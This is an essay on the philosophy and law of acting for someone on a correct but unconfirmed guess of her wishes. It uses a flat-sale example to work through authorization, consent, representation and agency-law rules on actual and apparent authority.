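# Acting for someone on a correct but unconfirmed guess of what she wants

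## What it means to act for someone, and the case of the correct guess

To act for someone is to do something in her place or on her side. An estate agent signs a contract for an owner, a daughter answers a doctor's questions for her unconscious father, and a member of parliament votes for a district. The person or body acted for is the principal, and whoever acts for her, or purports to, is a surrogate, with or without her authority. Often the principal has told the surrogate what she wants. In harder cases she has not, and he infers it from something else, such as how she chose last time or what people like her prefer. Doctors, politicians and software assistants all act on such inferences. Sometimes the inference is correct, and it is then hard to say what, if anything, the surrogate's act lacks.

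For example, Ines is selling her flat while she is abroad, and a buyer's offer expires tonight. She wants to accept it, and Tom does so in her name without asking her. In the base case, she had asked Tom to handle the sale, he cannot reach her, and he knows she has accepted similar offers before. Three variants each change one of these facts.

| Case | Had Ines asked Tom to handle the sale? | Can Tom reach her tonight? | Tom's evidence of what she wants |
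|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Yes | No | She has accepted similar offers before |
| No mandate | No | No | She has accepted similar offers before |
| Reachable | Yes | Yes, by phone, but he does not call | She has accepted similar offers before |
| Survey only | Yes | No | A survey in which 80% of owners would accept |

In every case, Tom sends the same acceptance and Ines wants it sent. Because his act always matches her wish, anyone who judges one case differently from another needs some other reason.

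### Preference, choice and confirmation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Ines "wants" to accept in the sense that she prefers a sale tonight at this price to keeping the flat and waiting. She might like a higher offer next week better than either, but nobody has made her one, so Tom's guess would still be correct. The ranking is hers, so it can differ from what would be best for her. People often have no ranking of things they have never had to compare. Some of these gaps close in only one way once the person reflects, while others could close in several. The example stipulates that Ines has no such gap, so she has a preference that Tom's guess can match.

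A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. Economists have at times tried to do without the distinction between preferences and choices. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences through choices and drop the reference to mental states, and some economists still treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. Their opponents, the mentalists, hold that preferences are states of mind, and point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a lottery. A strict follower of Samuelson could describe Ines only by what she has chosen before or would choose if someone put the offer to her. A mentalist can say more simply that she has a preference about tonight's offer, but that only Tom has made a choice about it.

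Tom has proxy evidence, meaning indirect evidence of what the principal wants, from her earlier acceptances and the survey. The usual inference from past choices is that if she took X when she could have had Y, she ranks X at least as high as Y. This inference can be wrong even when the observer has seen everything correctly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely goes without dessert when the only fruit left is one apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. Someone who had seen her choose when both fruits were there would wrongly guess that she would take the apple alone. Past choices can also mislead because people choose partly by what they expect to happen. If Ines took the earlier offers because she thought prices were about to fall, and she now expects them to rise, her record would wrongly suggest that she wants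 to accept again. The survey has a plainer weakness because it concerns other owners, one in five of whom would refuse.

Confirmation is the principal's own statement, before the act, that she wants it done. Tom never gets it in any version of the case. If Ines approves afterwards, that is what lawyers call ratification, which is different. Confirmation can be understood either as another piece of behaviour, to set beside her past choices, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Either way it is evidence, presumably much better evidence than a survey. Whether it is ever more than evidence is harder to settle, partly because it so often comes with authorization, the principal's grant to the surrogate of a power to act for her.

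Authorization and confirmation can each occur without the other. In the base case, Ines has authorized Tom to handle the sale but has confirmed nothing about this offer. Suppose instead that she never asked him to do anything, and he overhears her tell her sister on the phone that she hopes the offer gets accepted tonight. He has then heard from Ines herself what she wants, but she has given him no authority to act on it. If he rang her and she said "yes, accept it", she would be both confirming what she wants and authorizing him to do it.

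### Four questions that sound like one

Asking whether Tom acted for Ines could mean asking any of four things: whether he benefited her, whether he acted on her behalf, whether the act is attributable to her, or whether he was permitted to do it. These are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. Edlich and Vandieken point out in *Acting on Behalf of Another* (2022) that dictionaries explain "on behalf of" by phrases such as "in the interests of" and "for the benefit of", which fit a fundraiser well enough but a lawyer in court rather badly. Some writers use "in her behalf" for benefiting someone and "on her behalf" for representing her, but dictionaries disagree about whether English has that distinction.

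Tom was right about what Ines prefers, but it does not follow that she is better off. It nearly follows on the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her wishes. But wishes can rest on mistakes, and the theory's defenders usually count only those that would survive full information and calm thought. People also have preferences that are not about themselves. Suppose Ines wants to sell because her brother is in debt and she means to give him the money. Tom has got her what she wants, but she may end up poorer and no happier. On theories that measure welfare by material conditions or by happiness, what she wanted and what did her good can differ even more.

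Attribution means counting a surrogate's act as the principal's own. When a landlord sells a house through an estate agent, it is literally true that the landlord sold it. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026), which calls the surrogate a "proxy", analyses such a sale as one action made up of two events, the landlord's authorization and the agent's execution, and treats the landlord as its author. An act may also be the principal's under one description but not under another. Suppose a company has its spokesperson announce a new policy but leaves the wording open, and the spokesperson uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but it may be wrong to say that the company used those words. Similarly, it might be true that Ines sold her flat but false that she wrote the buyer a curt email at eleven at night.

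An act done on someone's behalf is also attributable to her in the estate agent's case, but not when the person acting merely takes her side. In an example from Edlich and Vandieken, students stop a thief from taking an absent classmate's laptop and tell him whose it is. They act on her behalf, but nobody would say that she stopped the thief.

Permission to act is also different from the power to commit someone. On Garcia-Godinez's account, an authorization transfers a power, which is more than lifting a prohibition. A neighbour could ring the buyer and ask him to wait another day without doing anything forbidden, but the call would not commit Ines to anything. A surrogate may also have the power to commit his principal and do wrong in using it. So whether Tom should have phoned in the reachable case is a separate question from whether the sale is Ines's.

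### Sake, interest and behalf

The question about behalf is the least clear of the four, because much of what people do for one another is kind or useful without being done on anyone's behalf in the legal sense. Edlich and Vandieken start with an example in which John and Sally are working at a table and Sally drops her pencil, perhaps without noticing. John, who is a helpful person, picks it up and hands it to her. He acts for her sake. In a second version, Chris picks it up because he is about to ask Sally for a favour and wants her in a good mood. Chris does exactly what John did, but he acts for his own sake.

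To act for someone's sake is to act out of concern for her interests. To act in her interest is to do something that benefits her, whatever the motive, and Chris does that just as John does. A person can even raise money that benefits refugees mainly for the sake of a partner whose political career will gain from it. Edlich and Vandieken argue that neither notion captures what an advocate or a trustee does. Those cases are distinctive because of the source of the agent's standing, that is, what puts him in a position to do the thing at all.

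Their name for this is normative other-directedness. Let A be the agent, B the other person and X the action. A's doing X is normatively other-directed if and only if

- the claims, duties or normative powers that A acts on in doing X derive from B's claims, duties or normative powers, and
- acting on such derived claims, duties or powers is part of what doing X consists in.

A claim is something that others owe a person. A normative power is the ability to change what people owe one another by an act such as promising, consenting or accepting an offer. As the owner of the flat, Ines has the power to turn the buyer's offer into a contract. If Tom's acceptance is genuine, he is using her power, whereas John uses nothing of Sally's when he bends down for the pencil.

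Acting for someone requires that the power derived from her be part of what the action consists in, which keeps the notion from covering too much. A guest may sit on Ines's balcony only because she, as owner, has let him in, so in a sense his being there depends on her right. But sitting on a balcony is not the exercise of anyone's right, so he does not sit there on her behalf. Accepting an offer is different, because without the power to accept, the acceptance is only words. The person acted for must also actually have the power. If the flat turned out to be her sister's, Tom could not sell it on Ines's behalf, however well he had understood her wishes.

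This definition does not mention motives or results, so Edlich and Vandieken can say that a person may act on another's behalf and against her interests. Their example is a lawyer who signs a contract for a client. Everyone may later agree that the lawyer should not have signed, and the lawyer may deserve the blame, but under at least some conditions the contract still binds the client. If the client authorized the signing of one specific agreement and the lawyer went beyond it, however, the signature is blameworthy and also has no effect. Whether an act is done on someone's behalf is therefore a separate question from whether it was appropriate. Garcia-Godinez makes a similar claim about attribution, that an authorized act need not be in the principal's best interest.

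This seems right about lawyers but less obviously right about everyone else. A rival view begins from the agent's reasons. According to SciPod's *Being on Someone's Side*, a popular account of work by the philosopher Neil Roughley, an agent acts on another person's behalf when he adopts one of her goals because he believes it is hers, and then acts for the reasons that goal supplies. If a friend needs medicine and the chemist is about to close, the closing time becomes a reason to hurry on her behalf. Fetching the medicine need not exercise any right or power of hers, so much ordinary help of this kind falls outside Edlich and Vandieken's definition, although most English speakers would say it was done on her behalf. Edlich and Vandieken could reply that they analyse only two central kinds of case, representation, in which the agent takes the other's place, and support, in which he stands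 beside her, and that they allow for others. That reply is fair, but it means that the phrase "on her behalf" will not settle much by itself.

Roughley and his rivals agree that benefiting someone is not enough to count as acting on her behalf. Someone who cleans a shared kitchen benefits the other users but need not be acting on behalf of any of them. They disagree about which facts about Tom matter. For Roughley, it matters what guided him. If Tom had accepted the offer because he was sick of showing people round the flat, and had given no thought to what Ines wanted, he would not have acted on her behalf, even though she happened to want the same thing. Edlich and Vandieken consider his reasons irrelevant and ask whether the power he used was hers and whether he acquired it legitimately.

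## Whether the principal must give authority, and must say so

If Tom used Ines's power when he accepted the offer, the natural explanation is that she gave it to him. Some philosophers hold that this is the only way he could have got it, so one person's act counts as another's own only if the other authorized it. If they are right, Tom cannot sell Ines's flat without her authorization, even if he knows exactly what she wants.

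### The argument for authorization

The argument has four premises:

1. Accepting an offer in a way that obliges the owner to sell is the exercise of a power that belongs to the owner.
2. When someone else exercises that power, the sale is the owner's own act only if he holds the power from her.
3. He holds it from her only if she has transferred it to him by authorizing him.
4. He holds only as much of it as she transferred, so his act must also fall within the terms of the authorization.

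So the sale is Ines's own act only if she authorized Tom and his acceptance falls within the terms she set. No step of the argument depends on what she wants tonight.

One person's conduct does not usually count as another's act, even when the other person asked for it. If a friend butters your bread at your request, you caused the buttering but did not butter the bread yourself. Yet when a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company has filed for bankruptcy. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains the difference by distinguishing between causing an event and constituting it. Someone standing in a ring of people around a house is part of what surrounds it, and two chess players' moves make up their game. Ludwig argues that a group's authorization of its surrogate is similarly part of what makes up the group's act.

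Ludwig's main example is a spokesperson. The members of a group agree on her and on a message, and when she reads it out, the group has announced something. This works because the group accepts that her delivery of the message will commit it, and the audience agrees, at least tacitly, to take her words that way. Ludwig calls her position a status role, meaning a function that a person can perform only because the parties accept that she has it. Without authorization, nobody's words commit the group to anything. If a stranger guessed the message and read it out word for word, the group would have announced nothing.

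The buyer of the flat is in the audience's position. He needs to know whether he has a commitment from the owner. If Tom's guessing Ines's wish correctly were enough to make the acceptance hers, the commitment would depend on a fact about her mind that the buyer cannot check.

Garcia-Godinez argues that one person can become another's surrogate only through a transfer of authority. He treats authorization as an agreement, formal or informal, and the surrogate must accept the role before he has it. Ines therefore could not make Tom her surrogate just by deciding that he is one. She can also transfer only the rights she has. If a man orders Brian to kill Scott and Brian does, people may say that the man killed Scott by proxy. Garcia-Godinez calls this loose language, because nobody has a right to kill that he could transfer. On his view, a mafia boss can "authorize" a killing only in the sense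 that one player in a board game can authorize another to buy a country.

However, this claim is too strong. Parents act for small children who never authorized them, and Edlich and Vandieken point out that a partly legal social practice puts parents in that position. Garcia-Godinez accepts that the law recognizes some agency without agreement, as in emergencies, but he does not count it as proxy agency, which protects his thesis partly by definition. It seems better to adopt a weaker premise, that the surrogate must get his power either from the principal or from a legitimate norm that puts him in her place. People will disagree about which norms are legitimate. Edlich and Vandieken mention societies in which a husband could sign contracts for his wife without her consent, and they leave open whether such husbands really represented their wives or people only thought they did. But it is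 hard to think of a norm that puts a friend in a competent adult's place because he knows her well, so the weaker premise gives the same answer about Tom.

### What a grant of discretion covers

Ludwig's spokesperson only conveys what others have decided, but most surrogates have to make decisions themselves. If a man gives a woman power of attorney to handle his investments as she judges best, and she buys shares in some company, he has bought them, though he may never have heard of the company. Ludwig adds that the man intentionally handles his investments through her but does not intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, if a club leaves hiring to its president and she hires John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them, although its members never shared an intention to hire either.

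Guessing is part of the job under a grant of authority like this. Someone who asks a friend to handle a sale expects him to settle questions she has not settled herself, presumably using what he knows about her. The sale is hers even if he guesses wrong. Suppose Ines stopped wanting to sell that morning, and Tom, who could not know this, accepted an offer on the basis of her record. She might have a complaint about how he did the job, but she would still have sold her flat, as long as the mandate covered accepting offers. The quality of Tom's evidence makes no difference either. If he has only a survey of other owners to go on, his decision may be careless, but it exercises Ines's power as much as it does in the base case.

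The one exception is that Ines could tell Tom beforehand to accept any offer she would want to accept. His authority tonight would then depend on whether his guess was right, and a correct guess would make the act hers only because she had said that it should. Such a mandate would be awkward, since neither Tom nor the buyer could be sure it covered the acceptance until they had asked her. An ordinary instruction such as "handle the sale for me" could be interpreted as implying the same condition, but usually it does not seem to, because people hand over a decision so that someone else can make it.

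A correct guess does not help someone who acts outside the terms of his mandate. Garcia-Godinez holds that a surrogate who exceeds his power is himself the author of what he does and owes compensation for any damage. He imagines a company that authorizes a spokesperson to talk about a new product and later forbids her to disclose prices. She discloses them because she has not heard about the change. Her ignorance may excuse her from blame, but the company can argue that it is not liable, because she no longer had the power to say that on its behalf. Similarly, if Ines had asked Tom to show people round and leave offers to her, his acceptance of the offer would fall outside the mandate, even though she wanted it accepted.

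Ines decided where Tom's mandate ends, so that limit matters even though she gets exactly the sale she wanted. By reserving the decision on offers, she kept the chance to think about each one, change her mind, or refuse for reasons Tom would never have guessed. If being confident and right about her wishes were enough to extend his mandate, she would have no way to keep any decision for herself.

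The terms need not be rigid, though. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, describes someone who lets a friend, an expert on modern art, decide how they spend their day at a museum. They find the museum hopelessly crowded. The friend's authority covered only the museum, yet it seems reasonable for her to go on deciding and to change the plan. Roth argues that authority to settle one thing often extends to sensible revisions of it, which nobody could have listed in advance. So if the buyer asked tonight to move the completion date by a week, Tom could probably agree, even if Ines had never mentioned dates. But Ines is abroad and can't object on the spot, as someone at the museum with her friend could, and that is a reason to read her mandate more narrowly.

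### Support without replacement

Edlich and Vandieken deny that acting on someone's behalf always needs her authority. They call what a lawyer or trustee does "normative replacement". A replaces B in some domain if some of B's claims, duties and powers there pass to A. B remains their primary holder, but for the time being A can act on them and B cannot. For example, a shareholder who gives her vote to a proxy has to leave the voting to him. This condition is probably too strict for Tom and Ines, since an owner who asks a friend to handle a sale can usually still accept an offer herself. But Edlich and Vandieken allow that the degree of replacement varies, and that the person represented may keep some of her powers.

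They contrast this with normative support, in which someone affirms or enforces another person's claims but remains a third party. On the metro, Kyle hears a man insult Sarah with a racist remark. Sarah pretends not to have noticed, and Kyle can tell that she would rather let it pass, but he confronts the man anyway. Edlich and Vandieken hold that Kyle acts on Sarah's behalf because his demand rests on her claim not to suffer such insults. In their view, he doesn't need her authorization, which he lacks, because members of a moral community have a general standing to press one another's claims.

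Kyle acts on Sarah's behalf even though he believes that she does not want him to. His case is an exception to the rule that acting on someone's behalf requires her authority, but it does little to show that correctly guessing her wishes can take the place of that authority. If support does not depend on her wishes, then guessing them correctly cannot be what makes an act support, although it may well bear on whether the act was decent.

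A supporter also cannot do everything that a representative can. He can insist on claims that the other person already has, but he cannot use her powers to change what she and others owe each other. The students who stopped the laptop thief can demand that he apologize to their classmate, but they cannot accept the apology for her. The same is true of accepting an offer. If the buyer had promised Ines to wait until Friday and then tried to back out, Tom could hold him to his promise on her behalf without a mandate, but he could not sell him the flat without one.

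Between people who are close, it can be hard to tell whether there is a mandate. Laura comes home in a bad mood and shoves her neighbour Alfred on the stairs, and her partner Trish apologizes to him in Laura's place. Edlich and Vandieken think the apology can be Laura's if the couple have an understanding that each may speak for the other in such situations. If Trish had asked Laura and Laura had refused, Trish would only be pretending to apologize for her. But couples seldom spell out these understandings, which are vague and keep being renegotiated. Trish's knowledge of what Laura wants may then be part of the evidence about what they have agreed, but it cannot replace the agreement, since Trish might be certain that Laura regrets the shove and also know that Laura insists on making her own apologies.

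### Representatives whom nobody chose

Politics seems to offer a stronger counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, democratic theorists have concentrated on people who hold elected or appointed office, and have tended to treat authorization and accountability as essential to representation. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, studies people who have neither. She defines an informal political representative as a person or group treated by an audience as speaking or acting for others on public matters, despite not having been elected or selected through a systematic procedure. Suppose that a woman makes a complaint of her own at a city council meeting, and the councillors take it as the complaint of her whole neighbourhood. She has become the neighbourhood's representative, perhaps without knowing it.

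On this account, a person becomes a group's representative when an audience treats her as one. The audience may do this by attributing her statements to the group, by relying on her for information about what the members want, or by inviting her to stand in for them. The group need not have authorized her, and she need not intend to speak for it. If representing someone required nothing more, the buyer could make Tom a representative of Ines just by treating him as one.

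But Salkin separates the role from the powers that can go with it. An audience can give a representative influence over what it believes about the group, but only the group can give her the power to make concessions in its name. In 1895 Booker T. Washington, speaking to Black and white southerners at an exposition in Atlanta, offered public concessions on behalf of all Black Americans and pledged their "patient, sympathetic help" to white southerners. His audiences gave him great influence by treating him as Black Americans' spokesman, and Salkin counts even his critic W. E. B. Du Bois among them. On her view, however, only Black Americans' authorization could have given him the power to make those concessions for them. A representative whom the group has authorized also has more discretion in how she represents it, and she may sometimes justifiably criticize members who do not keep a commitment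 she has made for them.

Salkin argues that an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if several conditions hold, one of which is that the person "has or would have" the group's authorization. So if a group would have agreed to someone speaking for it, that can help to justify listening to her, but she can concede things for the group only if it actually agreed. By analogy, the buyer might reasonably believe Tom when he says that Ines is keen to sell, because Tom knows her and she would not mind him saying so. That does not mean the buyer has an agreement with her.

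Salkin cares about responsiveness as well as authorization. She notes that elected bodies sometimes satisfy the interests of marginalized groups by happenstance, and she denies that this makes those bodies responsive to the groups. In her view, institutions should satisfy people's interests because they are those people's interests. This demand is separate from the demand for authority, since an elected member may have full authority and never consider what her constituents want, while an unelected campaigner may think about little else.

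### Acting on a demand or an intention

One could try to explain borrowed agency by who set the act in motion, without any transfer of power. On one proposal, a person acts vicariously when he responds to someone else's demand and she knew that the demand would probably succeed. Her purposes then help to explain what he does, as when a clerk shreds a file for reasons that only his manager knows. This covers more than authorization does, since Brian could kill Scott vicariously in this sense even though nobody could authorize him to. But it helps someone who guesses no more than authorization does. In the base case, Tom is responding to Ines's request to handle the sale. In the no-mandate case, she has demanded nothing of him, because an unspoken wish is not a demand.

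Roth is mainly concerned with a closer relation between two people, in which one acts directly on the other's intention. He begins with a single person. If you decide on Monday to go shopping on Saturday, then on Saturday you ordinarily just go. If you always had to decide again, there would have been little point in deciding on Monday. Roth thinks something similar can happen between two people. Philosophers of action have mostly assumed that it can't, and that if Lisa intends Roth to go to the store, he has to consider the matter and form an intention of his own. On Roth's view, when Lisa tells him to go, he may go on the strength of her decision without weighing the reasons for it. If someone asked him why he was going, he would soon have to refer them to her, and she could correct him if he went to the wrong place.

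He sets two conditions on this. The intention must be communicated in some way to the person who acts, and that person must also intend the action himself, meaning that he keeps the other's intention in force and carries it out. Tom's guess fails the first condition because he has had no word from Ines about tonight's offer. He inferred from the evidence that she would want to accept, and decided to accept. Ines may not even have had an intention for him to act on, since she could want the offer accepted without having decided anything. In the base case, Tom could perhaps act directly on her earlier intention to sell the flat, while making up his own mind about this buyer.

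Roth also asks where one person gets the authority to settle what another will do. He doubts that assent, the obvious source, covers every case. Suppose a stranger at the scene of an accident tells a bystander to call an ambulance, and he does. He had not agreed beforehand to take orders from her. If he agrees only after hearing the order, he is judging the order and so deciding for himself. Roth suggests that some of this authority may come simply from people's nature as social beings who deal with one another all the time.

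Even if that is right, the stranger only settles what the bystander is to do, while Tom would need the power to settle what Ines owes to a third person. A stranger's authority to tell you to call an ambulance does not include authority to sell your car to pay for it. The stranger also spoke, and Roth's example is about how little assent a person needs to give before another's words can guide him. It does not suggest that he could be guided without them.

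### Whether consent can be silent

So far, giving authority has meant doing something others can observe. But suppose Ines decides on the plane that Tom may accept any reasonable offer, means to write to him, and forgets. Tom, who has no mandate, guesses what she has decided. She had made up her mind, so it is not obvious that a forgotten email should matter so much.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about consent, which releases someone from a duty owed to the person who consents. If Ines consents to Tom staying in her flat for the weekend, he no longer wrongs her by staying. On the mental view, consent is a state of mind. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise is not made until the person promised has heard it, but they hold that consent exists as soon as someone has the right attitude. Hurtig also argues that there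 is good reason to accept a view of this kind. On this view, when Ines tells Tom that he can stay, she is informing him of a permission he already has. The view is attractive because a right over one's home protects one's will about who uses it, and someone who stays there with the owner's silent agreement does not go against her will.

Defenders of the behavioural view reply that the permission does not exist until she has expressed it. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high it must be communication. Other versions of the view require only an attempt to communicate. According to Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, the argument for Dougherty's position rests on accountability. If someone acts without a person's consent, she should be able to confront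 him and expect him to make it up to her. For that to happen, they must both believe that she did not consent, and each must believe that the other believes it. Creating a common belief about whether someone has consented requires public behaviour, and typically communication.

The views come apart over what Ines has done about Tom's weekend in the flat:

| What Ines has done | Mental view | An attempt to communicate is enough | Communication must succeed |
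|---|---|---|---|
| She would be glad to have him there but has not thought about letting him | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| She has silently decided that he may stay | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| She has sent him an email that never arrives | Consent | Consent | No consent |
| She has told him | Consent | Consent | Consent |

Suppose Ines silently decides to let Tom stay in her home for the weekend, and Tom guesses this and moves in on Friday. On the mental view, he does not wrong her. If his evidence was thin, he may have been reckless, which reflects badly on him, as it would on someone who walks off with an umbrella he thinks is a stranger's when it is his own. On Dougherty's view, if a weekend in someone's home counts as high stakes, Tom has stayed without consent and breached a duty to Ines, even though she was willing all along.

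The mental view has trouble with people who have made up their minds but are not ready to say so. Ines may have decided on Thursday evening to let Tom stay, but chosen to sleep on it before telling him. If her state of mind is enough, he was free to move in that night, and her waiting protected nothing. A defender can answer that she has not yet consented, because consent is an intention to release him now, and she intends to release him tomorrow only if she still feels the same. This answer seems right, but it makes silent consent much rarer than it first appeared, because most people who would say yes if asked have not yet released anyone from anything. Tom could therefore be right about what Ines wants, and even about what she would say, but wrong that she has consented.

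Some opponents also argue that consent cannot happen in the mind alone, however firm the intention. They say consent gives the other person a new reason through his recognition that she means to give him one, and he cannot recognize an intention she keeps to herself. Someone who holds the mental view will probably reject this description of consent.

The argument from accountability explains why people need to tell one another about their consent, but it may not show that consent must be communicated to exist. An act can wrong someone even if nobody ever discovers it or has to answer for it. By the same reasoning, there could be permissions that nobody discovers.

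Alexander and colleagues also object that Dougherty's view has mistaken implications about how culpable different people are. Suppose two men each spend a weekend in a friend's flat without asking. The first man's friend had silently decided to allow it, and the second man's would have been horrified. If neither owner consented, both men seem to have done the same wrong, yet it is natural to think that the second did something worse. Dougherty answers that his view has no such implications. Both men can lack consent without deserving equal blame. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that an owner's silent willingness makes some moral difference even if it is not consent. The remaining dispute is whether the first man wronged his friend and so owes her an apology.

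This does not quite settle whether an unspoken wish can authorize. Consenting releases someone from a duty, while authorizing gives him a power, and the case for silence is much weaker for powers. If Ines silently permits Tom to stay in the flat, nobody else has to know for the permission to take effect. If she could silently authorize him to sell it, he could put her under an obligation to a stranger who had no way of knowing about the authority. In this respect authorizing is more like promising, for which even Alexander and colleagues require communication. On Garcia-Godinez's account, authorizing also requires an agreement, and Tom cannot agree to something he has not heard. So someone can fully accept the mental view of consent and still deny that Ines gave Tom any authority on the plane.

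Ines need not have used words to authorize Tom, however. According to Ludwig, people help to authorize an organization's officers just by joining it, much as they accept contracts without reading the fine print. If Tom had handled Ines's last two sales, and she had left him the keys and the deeds before she flew, her conduct might amount to a mandate even though neither of them ever mentioned one.

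### Ines with and without a mandate

Tom has the same evidence about Ines in the base case and the no-mandate case, and his guess is equally good, but the evidence plays a different role in each. Dougherty (2021) argues in *The Scope of Consent* that consent consists in behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else behaves, and that evidence about how to interpret this behaviour determines what the consent covers. Authorization plausibly works in a similar way. In the base case Ines asked Tom to handle the sale, and it may be unclear whether she meant him to accept offers or only to deal with viewings and paperwork. Her past behaviour can help to settle this. If Tom accepted the earlier offers for her and she was content, he has good grounds for reading her request broadly. If she accepted each of them herself, the same record suggests that she prefers to do this herself,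 even though it also shows what she would probably decide.

In the no-mandate case, Ines has made no request for Tom to interpret. He can infer from her record, perhaps very reliably, what she would like to happen, but the record cannot show the extent of a power she never gave him. Without that power he has not replaced her, and the acceptance is his own act. He may still have acted for her sake, and even on her behalf in the loose sense in which one helps a friend. If Ines is pleased in the morning and adopts the acceptance, her adoption may make the sale hers by ratification.

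Whether Tom also wronged Ines by writing to the buyer in her name depends partly on the dispute about consent. On the behavioural view, he had no permission. On the mental view, he had permission only if she was willing for him to do it, and wanting it done is not enough. Ines might want the offer accepted tonight but strongly object to Tom accepting it, perhaps because she does not want him to know the price.

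Even very good evidence of what a principal wants does not give someone authority to act for her. Overhearing Ines's phone call would give Tom no more power over her flat than her sister has. If Ines had said the same words when Tom asked whether he should accept for her, he could have taken them as a yes.

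## How the law treats agents who guess and helpers who were not asked

Cases like Tom's reach court when somebody refuses to pay. An owner may deny that she agreed to a contract, or a helper may want back the money he spent on a neighbour who never asked for his help. Agency law determines when one person's act binds another. Civil-law countries, whose private law descends from Rome's, also have rules for people who look after someone else's affairs unasked. A correct guess about what the other person wanted matters little in agency law but rather more under the rules on unrequested help.

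### Actual authority

American judges often rely on the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules of the current agency Restatement. Section 1.01 requires the principal to manifest assent to the agent acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent to consent to do so. A manifestation is something she says or does, such as nodding, that shows her assent or intention, so a private wish does not qualify.

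Under Section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to do so, and his belief accords with what she has manifested to him. He must actually hold the belief, so someone who thinks he is defying the principal has no authority, even if he has misread her and she would be delighted. The belief must also rest on manifestations to him, so Ines's phone call to her sister gives Tom no authority. And he must believe that she wishes him to act, not just that she would like the result.

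Under section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, as well as acts necessary or incidental to her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, Paul asks Adam to auction his figurines. Adam may accept bids for him, since accepting bids is part of running an auction. If Paul asks him to buy some books, Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and adds a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

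Under this section, an agent benefits from knowing his principal well. If he knows that she uses a word in an unusual sense, her sense counts. Otherwise he must interpret her as a reasonable person in his position would, given the circumstances he knows and his duty of loyalty to her.

Whether an agent's belief is reasonable and whether it is correct are separate matters, so there are four possible cases:

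| What Ines told Tom, and what he believes | What Ines wants tonight | Does Tom have actual authority? |
|---|---|---|
| She told him to take any fair offer. He reasonably believes that she wishes him to accept this one | She wishes him to accept | Yes |
| The same | She changed her mind this morning and has not told him | Yes |
| She told him to leave offers to her. He has a hunch that she did not mean it | She would now be happy for him to accept, but has not told him | No |
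| The same | She does not want him to accept | No |

So in law, as in the philosophical argument for authorization, a correct guess is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, because Tom can act only on what he can know at the time, and Ines can correct him whenever she likes by telling him something different.

An inference about what the principal would say has legal force without any word from her in one case. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which he should reasonably conclude that she would no longer assent. Suppose Ines tells Tom to accept anything above a certain price, and the city then announces a metro station next door, doubling the flat's value. Tom ought to realize that her instruction no longer stands. But if he concludes from other news that she would now assent to something she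 never asked for, he gains no new authority. The law probably treats the two inferences differently because an agent who wrongly holds back usually causes his principal a delay or a missed chance, while one who wrongly goes ahead commits her to a deal with a stranger.

### Instructions that did not foresee the case

Since the test applies at the time of acting, an agent may have to interpret an old instruction in a situation the principal did not expect. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Third Restatement's reporter, or chief drafter, discusses the manager of a menagerie whose owner has told him to buy no more horses. Suppose a dealer then offers him a zebra. Whether he may buy it depends on the owner's reason for the instruction, not on the dictionary definition of "horse". The instruction plainly extends to zebras if she is short of stable room, but probably does not if she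 thinks visitors are bored with ordinary animals.

In another of DeMott's examples, a patrol meets an enemy general. Suppose its orders were only to look for a river crossing, and that it could capture him at little risk. The commander did not mention generals because he never expected the patrol to meet one. DeMott holds that an agent should act as the principal would have acted at that moment, so on this view the patrol should probably capture the general.

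DeMott's claim concerns people who already have instructions to interpret, so it is not a general permission to act on a guess. A civilian who captured the same general, correctly guessing that the commander would be pleased, would not be carrying out anyone's orders. The claim must also be consistent with an agent's duty under section 8.09 to comply with lawful instructions. If the menagerie's owner had said "no more horses, and that includes zebras, whatever you think of my reasons", the manager could not justify buying a zebra by arguing that she would have liked this one.

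An agent's freedom to act on a guess also depends on whether he can ask. The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), published in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009), is a model code by European legal scholars. No legislature has adopted it as a whole, so it is evidence of what a large group of specialists thought the law should be. Under the DCFR, an agent must ask for a direction when he learns something that requires the principal to decide something about the contract or his task. If he has to act before he can reach her, or she fails to give a direction she owes him, he may go by the "expectations, preferences and priorities" that she could reasonably be expected to have. If he thinks a direction conflicts with the purpose of his mandate, he must warn her.

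The DCFR even allows an agent to exceed his mandate if he has a reasonable ground for acting on the principal's behalf, has no reasonable opportunity to discover her wishes in the circumstances, and neither knows nor should know that she is against it. The principal must then treat him as if he had stayed within the mandate. This rule applies only between agent and principal and does not by itself create a contract between her and a third party. DeMott's claim seems most plausible in the same kind of situation, where the agent has a task and cannot consult anyone about it. When he can consult the principal, letting her decide is usually the best way to act as she would have acted.

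### Apparent authority

A principal can also be liable on a contract she never authorized. *Apparent Authority* (Open Casebook, 2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. The third party's belief must again come from something the principal herself said or did. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2004) gives the example of a head office that tells a customer its sales manager may sell flour. The office later withdraws his authority but does not tell the customer, so the manager's next sale still binds the firm. Tom could not gain apparent authority just by telling the buyer he speaks for Ines, because the buyer's belief would then come only from Tom.
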